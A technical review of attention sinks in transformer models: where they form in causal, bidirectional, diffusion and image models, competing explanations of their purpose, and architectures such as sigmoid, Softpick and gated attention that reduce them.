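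Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested trained models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position and changed nothing else. In a separate experiment, they forced token 16 to attend only to itself, as the first token must. Li and colleagues had already done this to one token in Llama-2-7B, and Kiya and colleagues extended the test to five models. The table gives the share of heads with a sink on each token, using the threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens without a BOS token.

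| Model | Token 1, normal | Token 1, key rotated | Token 16, normal | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.05% | 92.73% | 0.73% | 83.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.18% | 91.33% | 0.12% | 74.24% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.73% | 79.31% | 0.00% | 50.85% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.37% | 75.47% | 0.00% | 47.03% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.43% | 15.25% | 3.73% | 15.09% |

Rotating the first key made almost no difference in the four models that have a strong sink without a BOS token, so those models don't need that key to be unrotated. The result is weaker evidence about training, since rotary encoding could have influenced where the sink formed even if the finished model no longer depends on it. Kiya and colleagues also changed only the key, not the queries, and they accept that this can't rule out every contribution from the encoding.

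When Kiya and colleagues forced token 16 to attend to itself, a second sink formed there in all five models, though it was weak in Mistral. Most of this effect came from the early layers. Changing only layers 1 to 3 produced 90% to 93% as many heads with a sink on token 16 as changing all layers did.

### Attending to itself, or avoiding a mixture?

A token that attends only to itself also has an unmixed attention output, consisting of a single value vector. Kiya and colleagues suspected that the sink depends on the unmixed output rather than on the token attending only to itself. To separate the two, they used texts made of one repeated token. All the values are then the same, so the attention output is unmixed even when a token spreads its attention widely.

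None of the five models formed a first-token sink on texts of 64 identical tokens, as Gu and colleagues had already found for Llama and Mistral. Kiya and colleagues then inserted one different token near the start, so that later outputs mixed information from both tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared on the tokens before the inserted one and subsided after it. When the different token came second, 80.42% of heads in that model had a sink on the first token, compared with 79.55% in Llama-2-7B and 54.04% in Qwen2-7B.

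The evidence is weaker in the other two models. The share was 15.68% in Mistral and zero in Pythia-1B, although forcing token 16 to attend to itself had worked well in Pythia. Unmixed values are therefore a good explanation for three of the five models, but something else must contribute in Pythia.

Repetition can also create sinks deep inside an ordinary prompt. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a text starts with a fixed prefix and then repeats one token, the last token's representation approaches the one it would have on its own. This happens because the prefix's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the repetitions increase. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token in a way that one neuron can detect perfectly, and it marks tokens in a long repetition the same way. Those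 tokens then acquire huge hidden states and attract about as much attention as a normal first token. Yona and colleagues use this to explain why models asked to repeat a word many times may drift into unrelated text. They could also trigger the same effect with a run of similar tokens.

The proof covers encodings, such as rotary encoding, that act only on queries and keys and have a bounded effect. GPT-2 instead adds position vectors to the hidden state, so identical tokens remain distinguishable. Fu and colleagues found that its first-token sink persisted when the input was one repeated token, while the sinks in Llama 2 and in Bloom, which uses ALiBi, disappeared. Consistent with this, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2 builds its sink from the first position vector. An encoding that writes position into the hidden state can therefore single out the first token, but with one that only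 adjusts attention scores, the model has to rely on the mask or on a recognisable token.

Rotary encoding can still affect whether a sink persists on long inputs. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes queries and ordinary keys as two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, which makes the scores between them mostly negative. The sink's key lies near the origin, so its score is close to zero and is usually the highest. At distances beyond the training length, rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap, and ordinary keys begin to score higher than the sink. On texts this long, attention to the sink fell to zero with rotary encoding and stayed stable without it. This is evidence that rotary encoding can destroy a sink, but it doesn't explain why the sink formed on the first token.

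### Two-way attention

When attention runs in both directions, the mask treats all positions alike. The first token attends to every other token, so its attention output is as mixed as theirs. A sink has to form on something else that the model can recognise in most inputs. This may be a special token, a position marked by the encoding, or common content that carries little information, such as a full stop or a patch of plain background in an image. (Some image models develop sinks on patches with unusually large hidden states.)

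BERT has special tokens at both ends of its input and another separator between sentences. According to Ruscio and colleagues, attention in BERT and the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa favours the start in early layers and the end in deeper ones. In XLM-RoBERTa, all 77 specialised heads attended to a start or end token. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to the position vectors, but in these models the first and last positions always hold special tokens, so the tokens' identity could also explain it. The separator in the middle of a BERT input also attracts attention, which suggests that identity accounts for at least part of the effect. Kiya and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that the separator's value vectors are small. The first token in Llama 3 8B also has small value vectors.

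Sink position is easier to study in diffusion language models, because their sinks can move while the model generates text. These models start from a sequence of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps, using two-way attention throughout. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them. In LLaDA-8B, sinks consistently formed on punctuation, white space and end-of-sequence tokens. They often stayed in place for several steps and then vanished. In some deep layers, masked tokens attended to one sink and tokens already filled in attended to another.

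In Dream-7B, by contrast, sinks often started at the rightmost masked token and moved left as the model filled in the text, whatever the tokens were. In MMaDA-8B, a text and image model based on LLaDA, sinks were rarer and mostly stayed in place.

Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream relies on position because its developers started from a trained causal model. They may be right, but a sink inherited directly from such a model would probably fall on the first token, whereas Dream's falls on the last masked one. The cause remains uncertain because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in data and training method. The models do show that two-way attention allows several sink patterns, which differ even between LLaDA and MMaDA, although one is derived from the other.

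Moving sinks may also hurt performance. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) replaced the moving sinks of diffusion language models with a dedicated token in a stable position, and performance improved consistently. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, the strongest sink was at the first position less than 0.1% of the time.

### Telling position from content

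One attention map can't show whether a sink depends on a position or on the token there. Researchers can test this by moving the token and checking whether the sink moves with it, stays at the original position, or appears in both places. Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in three models. The figures are again shares of heads with a sink.

| Model | Position 1, BOS in place | Position 1, BOS moved away | Position 16, BOS moved there |
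|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.21% | 91.78% | 75.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.79% | 88.56% | 43.12% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 98.33% | 16.75% | 63.76% |

With the BOS token in its usual place, the three models looked nearly the same. After the swap, most heads in the Llama models still had a sink at position 1, and many had another on the BOS token. In Mistral, the sink mostly moved with the BOS token. Position and content can therefore both produce sinks in the same model, so the question is how much each contributes.

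In models like Llama, the "positional" sink depends on a token having no earlier context mixed into it, rather than on its position number, since the forced self-attention experiments put a sink on token 16 without changing that number. Transformer-XL, an older causal model, has sinks on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its training on successive blocks of text, where each block carries information over to the next. The first token of a block therefore usually has earlier context available, unlike the first token of a text in Llama.

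The way researchers average attention maps also affects which sinks they find. Averaging many texts position by position preserves a sink that is always on the first token, but blurs one that falls on full stops, because full stops occur in different places in different texts. Grouping the weights by token type reveals the sinks on full stops. Looking only at the first position can mislead even within one model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* tested a Pythia model trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. When the test texts grew from about 4,000 tokens to 8,000, the first token's average share of attention fell from 0.015 to 0.008, while the average for the strongest sinks, wherever they were, stayed at 0.058.

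## What purpose does a sink serve?

Sinks form on different tokens in different models, but almost every transformer that uses softmax develops them, which suggests that they are useful. The most common explanation is that a sink lets a head contribute nothing to a token. Researchers have also argued that sinks stop tokens from becoming too similar, that some tasks are impossible without them, and that some sinks pass on information. These explanations are mostly compatible, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

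### Switching a head off

Suppose a token gives weight *a* to the sink in some head. The head's output for that token is

$$o = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,\bar{v}$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of all the other values, which is what the head would output if the sink were missing. If $v_s$ is close to zero, only the second term matters. At *a* = 0.95, the head adds a twentieth of what it would otherwise add, and the residual connection carries the token through almost unchanged. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, describes sinks more generally as a means of rescaling everything else. On that view, switching a head off is the extreme case, and smaller weights on the sink merely turn its output down.

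Individual heads seem to switch on and off in this way. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to a sink on Wikipedia articles and to a variety of tokens on code from GitHub.

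These observations show where weight goes, and an intervention on Mistral 7B adds causal support. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) took the weight that a head gives to its sink and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the layers tested, this did more damage than setting the head's entire output to zero, so spare weight is harmful if it lands on ordinary tokens. The comparison doesn't show that the sink itself adds nothing. Testing that would require zeroing only the sink's value.

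The do-nothing account also helps explain why a sink can be vital when many of the heads that use it are not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility and asks whether such heads can be pruned. Deleting a head that is nearly always off should change little, but deleting the sink switches on all the idle heads at once, as in the sliding-window experiment. Losing a sink does less harm to diffusion language models. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking their strongest sinks during generation lowers performance only slightly, and suggests that two-way attention lets information travel by other routes. Since these models often have several sinks, the remaining ones may also absorb the spare weight.

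### Keeping tokens distinct

Training leaves most heads idle most of the time. Barbero and colleagues argue that this protects the model from over-mixing. Attention adds an average of other tokens to each token, and if this happens often enough, all the tokens end up alike. In a simplified transformer with only attention layers and no residual connections, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Long texts cause a related problem, because two identical tokens at the end receive almost the same average and become hard to tell apart.

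To measure mixing, they ask how much the final vector of token *j* can change when the initial vector of token *i* changes slightly. They prove the following bound for a model with *L* layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here *C* limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Each path is a chain of tokens with one step per layer. For each step, $\bar{\alpha}$ adds up the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the path stays at the same token. If a sink cuts the weights between ordinary tokens to a tenth, a path with three such steps contributes a thousandth as much. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it assumes the attention weights stay fixed when the input changes.

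They then tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token, which also removed the sink. Attention maps also became smoother. This intervention removes more than the sink, however. A model always trained with a BOS token may work badly without one, so some of the extra spread could come from general damage.

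Over-mixing should be worse in models that handle longer texts, so those models should need more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common as the sequences got longer, while prediction errors stayed comparable.

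Larger models should also need more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, with the strict threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a sink on the first token rises from 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73.49% at 70 billion and 78.29% at 405 billion. The often repeated "80%" comes from the last figure. It is a share of heads, although Barbero and colleagues also describe it in their introduction as a share of attention. Each of those heads gives the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average, so the figure implies only that at least about 63% of all attention goes there.

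Both trends fit the over-mixing argument, but they also fit a simpler version of the do-nothing account. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens whose small weights add up, and a larger model may have more specialised heads that are rarely relevant. The Llama models also differ in depth, width and number of heads all at once. In an earlier experiment, Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only on late positions, where mixing should be worst. Sinks became much rarer and the model predicted text just as well, which fits the over-mixing argument poorly.

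Another set of 120-million-parameter models, trained on 30 billion tokens, differed in how their training sequences were put together. Training normally joins documents into sequences of fixed length, here 2,048 tokens. A mask can keep tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. Barbero and colleagues combined these options with different uses of the BOS token and counted sinks with a threshold of 0.3:

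| Training setup | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask between documents, no BOS | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| No mask, BOS always first in the sequence | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| No mask, BOS always first in the sequence | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Mask between documents, no BOS | Text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Mask, BOS before each document | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
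| Mask, BOS before each document | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Mask, BOS always first in the sequence | BOS and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Mask, BOS always first in the sequence | Text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and 7.56 to about 1,900. A model trained with a BOS token always in first position therefore loses both its sink and its ability to predict text when that token is missing. If a model is trained without a BOS token, the sink forms on whatever token comes first. The paper concludes that sinks seem inevitable, but among the models that work properly, the share of heads with a sink ranges from 28% to 91% with almost no difference in loss. At least at this size, a model can evidently predict text well with far fewer sinks than training usually produces.

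Attention doesn't have to make tokens more alike once residual connections and learned matrices are taken into account. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, showing that a head's value and output matrices can counteract the mixing. They then measured the cosine similarity between tokens in Llama 3 8B. The learned matrices made tokens less alike, but the attention weights had a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction. When they replaced the real attention weights with even ones, similarity rose considerably, as it did in Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B.

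This is good evidence that spreading attention widely would cause over-mixing in trained models. But it doesn't show that sinks in particular are the remedy, because a head in which every token attended only to itself would also mix nothing.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that a softmax model must have a sink for one kind of task, called a trigger-conditional task, which imitates heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma. Each sequence begins with a BOS token that has no content. Every token after it contains random numbers, and one of these tokens, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero.

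If the contents are 4, 8 and 6, and the trigger is the third token after BOS, the correct outputs are 0, 0 and 6. A token's value can't be zero, because it is needed for the output at the trigger. But any weight the token receives before the trigger adds some of that value to an output that should be zero.

For a model with one attention layer, the theorem can be put as follows. Choose any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, both above zero. There is then an error level η such that every softmax model whose worst error is at most η satisfies

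$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where $\alpha_{i,1}$ is the weight that token *i* gives to BOS. As the error approaches zero, the weight on BOS approaches 1.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that an almost perfect model sometimes gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. Removing other tokens can only increase that weight, so Ran-Milo can reduce the problem to very short sequences, where nothing can cancel the token's value. The value must therefore be close to zero, and this holds for a range of possible contents. Take two tokens from that range that differ clearly in one number, and place each in a three-token sequence between BOS and the trigger. The correct averages at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But because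 the model's values for both tokens are close to zero, its outputs can differ noticeably only along the direction of the trigger's own value. A single direction can't account for differences in every number, so the model must be wrong on at least one of these sequences.

The argument depends on weights having to sum to 1. Ran-Milo also constructed a one-layer model with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens so far, without making them sum to 1. This model solves the task exactly and gives BOS no weight. Away from the trigger, every score is zero and so is the output. OpenAI's GPT-OSS keeps softmax but adds a trainable number to each head's total, which MIT HAN Lab says lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens".

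In experiments with 16-token sequences, a trained one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the BOS token at every non-trigger position. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy without a sink. Sinks also formed in every head of a softmax model with two layers of two heads. In a model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink.

The theorem is a strong result about the task, but it applies only in a limited way to large language models. It requires nearly zero error on every input, whereas a head in a language model can add a little noise without much harm. The theory leaves out residual connections and feed-forward networks, which might compensate for an unwanted output. The task also provides exactly one token whose content is never needed. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer puts nearly all its attention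 weight on BOS at one non-trigger position, whereas Llama 3 8B has sinks in nearly every head. Still, the theorem shows that sinks need not be an accident of training, because a better optimiser would not remove the sink from a softmax head that has to behave like the one in the task.

Súkeník and colleagues object in particular to the assumption that any two tokens that can occur somewhere in a sequence can also occur right after BOS, which is a strong requirement for text. They prove a more general result that takes position into account. It covers heads that output zero for some tokens and copy an earlier token for others. Without a sink, such a head might output zero by mixing values that cancel, or by having a token attend to itself when its own value is zero. Both alternatives fail if later tokens may need to copy those same values. The proof assumes that BOS has a value of zero and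 that the hidden states satisfy certain geometric conditions, which they found to hold in trained language models.

### Attending to itself instead

A head that must output exactly zero needs a sink under these conditions, but a head that only has to avoid mixing tokens can instead have each token attend to itself, which produces a bright diagonal in the attention map. Súkeník and colleagues found heads with at least 40% of their weight on the diagonal in all three models they checked. These heads made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B.

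Sinks may be more common because they need smaller weights, which weight decay favors. Take a sequence of *N* tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. To produce a sink, the combined query and key matrix only has to point every query at one key, and the weight decay penalty is κ√*N*, where κ sets how sharply the head attends. To produce a diagonal, where each token attends to itself, the matrix needs a separate direction for each token, and the penalty is κ*N*. For 100 tokens, the penalties are 10κ for the sink and 100κ for the diagonal.

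How a sink compares with a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself, also depends on the rest of the block. In the diagonal pattern, each token receives a transformed copy of its own content, so the head works like a small feed-forward network. A model with a sink has to compute that change elsewhere if it is useful. When the change isn't useful, the diagonal pattern does harm, even if it is easy to implement.

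Súkeník and colleagues compared the total costs of a sink and a diagonal on a task in which some tokens copy the token before them and the rest need only a change based on their own content. They derived a condition under which the sink has the lower cost. With suitable position vectors, the sink's cost grows with the logarithm of the text length, and the diagonal's grows in proportion to the length. They also trained single blocks on the task. Beyond 100 tokens, each doubling of the length raised the cost by about 6% with a sink and about 92% with a diagonal.

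Similar tokens make the diagonal even harder to produce, because each token's query has to score higher with its own key than with the keys of near-identical tokens. In a second task, the diagonal became harder to produce as the tokens in a group became more alike, while the sink did not.

This plausibly explains why sinks are common, and the small experiments agree with the theory. But the theorems cover only one block with one head and fixed position vectors. Súkeník and colleagues sketch an extension to rotary encoding, which Llama and Gemma use, but don't fully prove it. The argument also doesn't explain why diagonal heads are about sixteen times as common in Gemma 7B as in Llama 3.1 8B.

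### Sinks that add something

The do-nothing account works only if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, so tokens that attend to them receive something. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a dispute between those who see a sink as a null position and those who see it as a staging area, where a model stores information to use later.

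A BOS token at the start of a causal model's input attends only to itself, so its value in a given head is the same for every text and contains nothing about what follows. It therefore can't serve as a staging area. *BOS Summary* (2026) changes this by letting the BOS token attend to later tokens while the model reads the prompt. In an unmodified model, the BOS token can pass on only a fixed vector in each head, but this may still be useful because different tokens can take different amounts of it.

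A sink later in the text can collect information from earlier tokens and mark the tokens after it. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls this marking "catch, tag, and release", after the way biologists track fish. A sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens (catch), and its value adds the same vector to each of them (tag). The tokens then carry this vector to later layers (release), where other heads can use it to pick out the group.

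They illustrate this with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Given 7, 2, a separator, 4 and 6, the answer is 5. In the first layer, the 4 and the 6 give almost all their attention weight to the separator, which tags them with a large number in a reserved coordinate. The 7 and the 2 come before the separator, so they can't attend to it and stay untagged. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tagged tokens and to no others, which gives the average.

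Zhang and colleagues claim that averaging makes this mechanism necessary, but their theorem shows only that one set of weights solves the task this way. Unlike the theorem about trigger-conditional tasks, it does not rule out other solutions. The version published at NeurIPS, *Attention Sinks*, makes the weaker claim that the mechanism can solve such a task and emerges in training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in a real language model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. A head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs fell into two groups according to which sink a token attended to. The grouping was still visible in layer 17. This shows that the tag survives, but not that later layers use it.

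They also compared three ways of compressing the model by half. OATS preserves a simple component of the weight matrices that they found causes the sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT do not. On the MMLU knowledge test, all three did about equally well when the prompt contained no solved examples. As the number of examples rose to five, OATS did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT version didn't benefit from the examples. The result fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart. But the methods change many other things in the weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the loss of sinks caused the gap.

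Later work suggests that tags can have meaning. In *Attention Sinks*, probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states) could use the tags to classify statements as true or false. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a detector for false statements that relied most on sinks with long value vectors. These findings show that information is available at or through some sinks, but not that the language model itself uses it.

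Zhang and colleagues consider their account compatible with the others. They suggest that the first token mainly serves to switch heads off, and that tagging explains sinks that form later and depend on the text.

The clearest test of whether both kinds exist comes from image models. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* separates sinks that suppress a head's output from "broadcast" sinks, which add a shared vector to many tokens. An attention map can't distinguish them, but the length of the sink's value can. Suppose that a sink receives at least 1 − ε of a token's weight and the head's output has length at most δ. If the longest value in the head has length *V*, the sink's value satisfies

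$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05*V*, the limit is about a tenth of *V*, so a strong sink that switches a head off must have a short value vector. A broadcast sink has a longer value vector, and the head's outputs all point in nearly the same direction.

The largest DINOv2 model, an image encoder from Meta, contains both kinds of sink. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and added almost the same vector to every token. Adding registers, extra tokens that represent no part of the image, moved most of the sinks onto those tokens, but both kinds remained.

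Interventions on trained image models confirmed that the two kinds work differently. For sinks with short values, setting the value to zero changed the final image representation very little, while giving the sink an ordinary token's value or removing the attention to it changed the representation much more. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller one. Broadcast sinks therefore add mostly the same content for every image. But sinks can carry information specific to the input when a task requires it, as one did in a small model trained to copy one token's content to all the others.

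*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* provides a further causal test of the do-nothing account by comparing image models trained with and without a gate that can reduce a head's output to zero. If some sinks exist only to switch heads off, the gate should make them unnecessary. With the gate, sinks of this kind fell from 0.25 per image to 0.00, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. These results don't transfer directly to the first token of a language model, because image models use two-way attention and any token can gather information.

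Adding a separate path for shared information, along with a penalty for carrying that information through attention, reduced broadcast sinks in the gated model to 0.53 per image. In a model without the gate, the same changes reduced them to 0.04 per image, but ImageNet classification accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. The model with both the gate and the path reached 60.6% accuracy, even though it had about six times as many broadcast sinks as the ordinary model.

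## Can a transformer be built without sinks?

Transformers can be built without sinks. Researchers have trained language models of up to 15 billion parameters that give the first token very little attention, and the best of them predict text better than ordinary models of the same size. In all of these models, a head can add almost nothing to a token without needing a sink. Giving heads another place to put spare attention weight has been less effective, and in large models sinks on the first token have remained.

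### An extra term in the denominator

The simplest change adds 1 to the denominator of softmax. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score of token *i* against token *j*, the weight becomes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Evan Miller proposed this in 2023, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts. It has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose score and value are both zero. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) calls this a null state, which takes some of the total weight while the real tokens keep their proportions to one another. In the earlier example of four tokens that all score −10, each now gets a weight of about 0.000045 instead of 0.25, so the head outputs almost nothing.

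The extra 1 makes sinks rarer but doesn't remove them. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, trained models of 340 million parameters for 10,000 steps with several kinds of attention. With ordinary softmax, 34.89% of heads had a sink on the first token. The extra 1 lowered that to 16.36% and reduced the largest activation from 271 to 84. They didn't test accuracy on these short runs. MIT HAN Lab describes a related experiment with models of 160 million parameters and a sliding window. A model trained with the extra 1 still needed several of its first tokens to stay stable, while a model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed only that token.

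A fixed 1 in the softmax denominator may be too small for long texts. If 4,096 tokens all score 0, the null state gets a weight of only 1/4,097. For it to get 95% of the weight, each token would have to score about −11.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS replaces the 1 with a number that each head learns:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b}+\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Here *b* is the head's learned sink score, which is the same for every query. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the sink's share before it multiplies the weights by the values, and does not rescale the rest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the change adds only 2,304 parameters to about 117 billion. Su and colleagues note that another language model, MiMo-V2-Flash, uses the same method.

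In short training runs by Zuhri and colleagues, 8.78% of heads still had a sink on the first token despite a learned sink score. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found first-token sinks in the smaller GPT-OSS model. They were stronger in some layers than in others, probably because alternate layers can attend only to the last 128 tokens. The paper's hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that heads use the first token because the learned score has no value vector, so a head that needs to add a fixed vector must get it from a real token.

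The Chinese company MiniMax tested a learned sink score but left it out of its final design because perplexity on agent tasks did not improve consistently. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 109-billion-parameter model in which each query attends only to selected blocks of the text. In a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, the learned score took up much of the attention weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in several others.

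The design that Lai and colleagues kept has ordinary sinks. In the two layers they show, every sampled head gives the first token a substantial share of its attention. The component that selects blocks also learned to choose the first block, although no rule required it to. Nearly every query then uses that block, so they had to divide the work on it into chunks to keep the GPU from stalling.

By contrast, an extra trainable key completely removed the first-token sink in the small models of Gu and colleagues described above. The score against an extra key depends on the query, so some tokens can use the sink more than others, as MIT HAN Lab notes about its dedicated sink token. A single learned score is the same for every query, so a query can shift weight to the sink only by lowering its scores against all the real tokens. This difference could explain why MiniMax's first-token sinks survived,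 but its pilot model was also more than a hundred times larger than Gu and colleagues' models.

### Replacing softmax

Gu and colleagues also removed the requirement that the weights sum to 1. In sigmoid attention without normalisation, each weight depends on one score only:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s_{ij})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

If a sigmoid replaces softmax, a head's weights no longer have to sum to 1, so it can give every token a weight close to zero. In models of about 60 million parameters, this change cut the share of heads with a first-token sink from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to 1 again, raised the share to 30.24%. The two sigmoid models differ only in that division, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that the fixed sum produces sinks. But the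 fixed sum seems to matter only when weights can't be negative. Another variant kept a form of normalisation but allowed negative weights, and only 0.19% of its heads had a sink, though its loss was higher at 3.85.

The result held in the largest models trained, which had a billion parameters. Sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.11% to 2.46%, and massive activations disappeared. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

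Other designs keep more of softmax but allow weights of exactly zero. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) proposed stretching the softmax weights and then clipping them:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens gives each about 0.016 before clipping, so clipping makes its output exactly zero. The purpose of clipping was to remove extreme activations, which make it hard to store a model's numbers with fewer bits.

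Softpick, the function that Zuhri and colleagues propose, gives zero weight to every token with a negative score:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}}-1,\,0)}{\sum_m |e^{s_{im}}-1|}$$

Softpick gives tokens with negative scores no weight but still counts them in the denominator. If one token scores 2 and three others score −1, the first gets 0.77 and the others get 0, so the weights sum to 0.77 instead of 1. Zuhri and colleagues also tried a version that left negative scores out of the denominator. Its weights sum to 1 whenever any score is positive, and 25.60% of its heads had a sink, compared with none for softpick in the same short runs.

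Softpick also removed all sinks in longer training runs. At 340 million parameters, the Softpick model was about as accurate as the softmax model. At 1.8 billion, it was less accurate, scoring 43.51% against softmax's 49.43% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 68.60% against 72.73% on easy science questions. Zuhri and colleagues trained both models with the same settings, so settings tuned for Softpick might reduce the gap.

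### Gating a head's output

The most successful design leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a gate:

$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised hidden state of the attending token, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The attention weights still sum to 1, but a gate close to zero nearly removes the head's output, regardless of which tokens received the weight.

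Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their main models had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The table covers versions trained on 400 billion tokens and gives the largest activation as an average over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
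| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On the output, one value per entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| On the output, one value per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

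The last row is good evidence that sinks serve to switch heads off. Its gate depends on the input and is specific to each head, like the best model's gate, but it can't close, and the sink remained almost as strong as without a gate. The best model's gate had an average value of only 0.116. A gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left a strong sink, which again shows that sinks don't require massive activations. Qiu and colleagues say that this gate did not reduce attention to the first token, although in their own figures that attention fell by about a third.

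Removing sinks doesn't account for all of the improvement in perplexity, since the gate that can't close provided nearly half of it while leaving the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the way a head transforms values. A head multiplies them by two matrices in succession, which is equivalent to multiplying by one, but a gate between the two allows more complex functions. Extra parameters are not the main reason for the gain, because the version with one gate value per head adds only 1.6 million and did better than an ungated model with 201 million more parameters in additional query heads.

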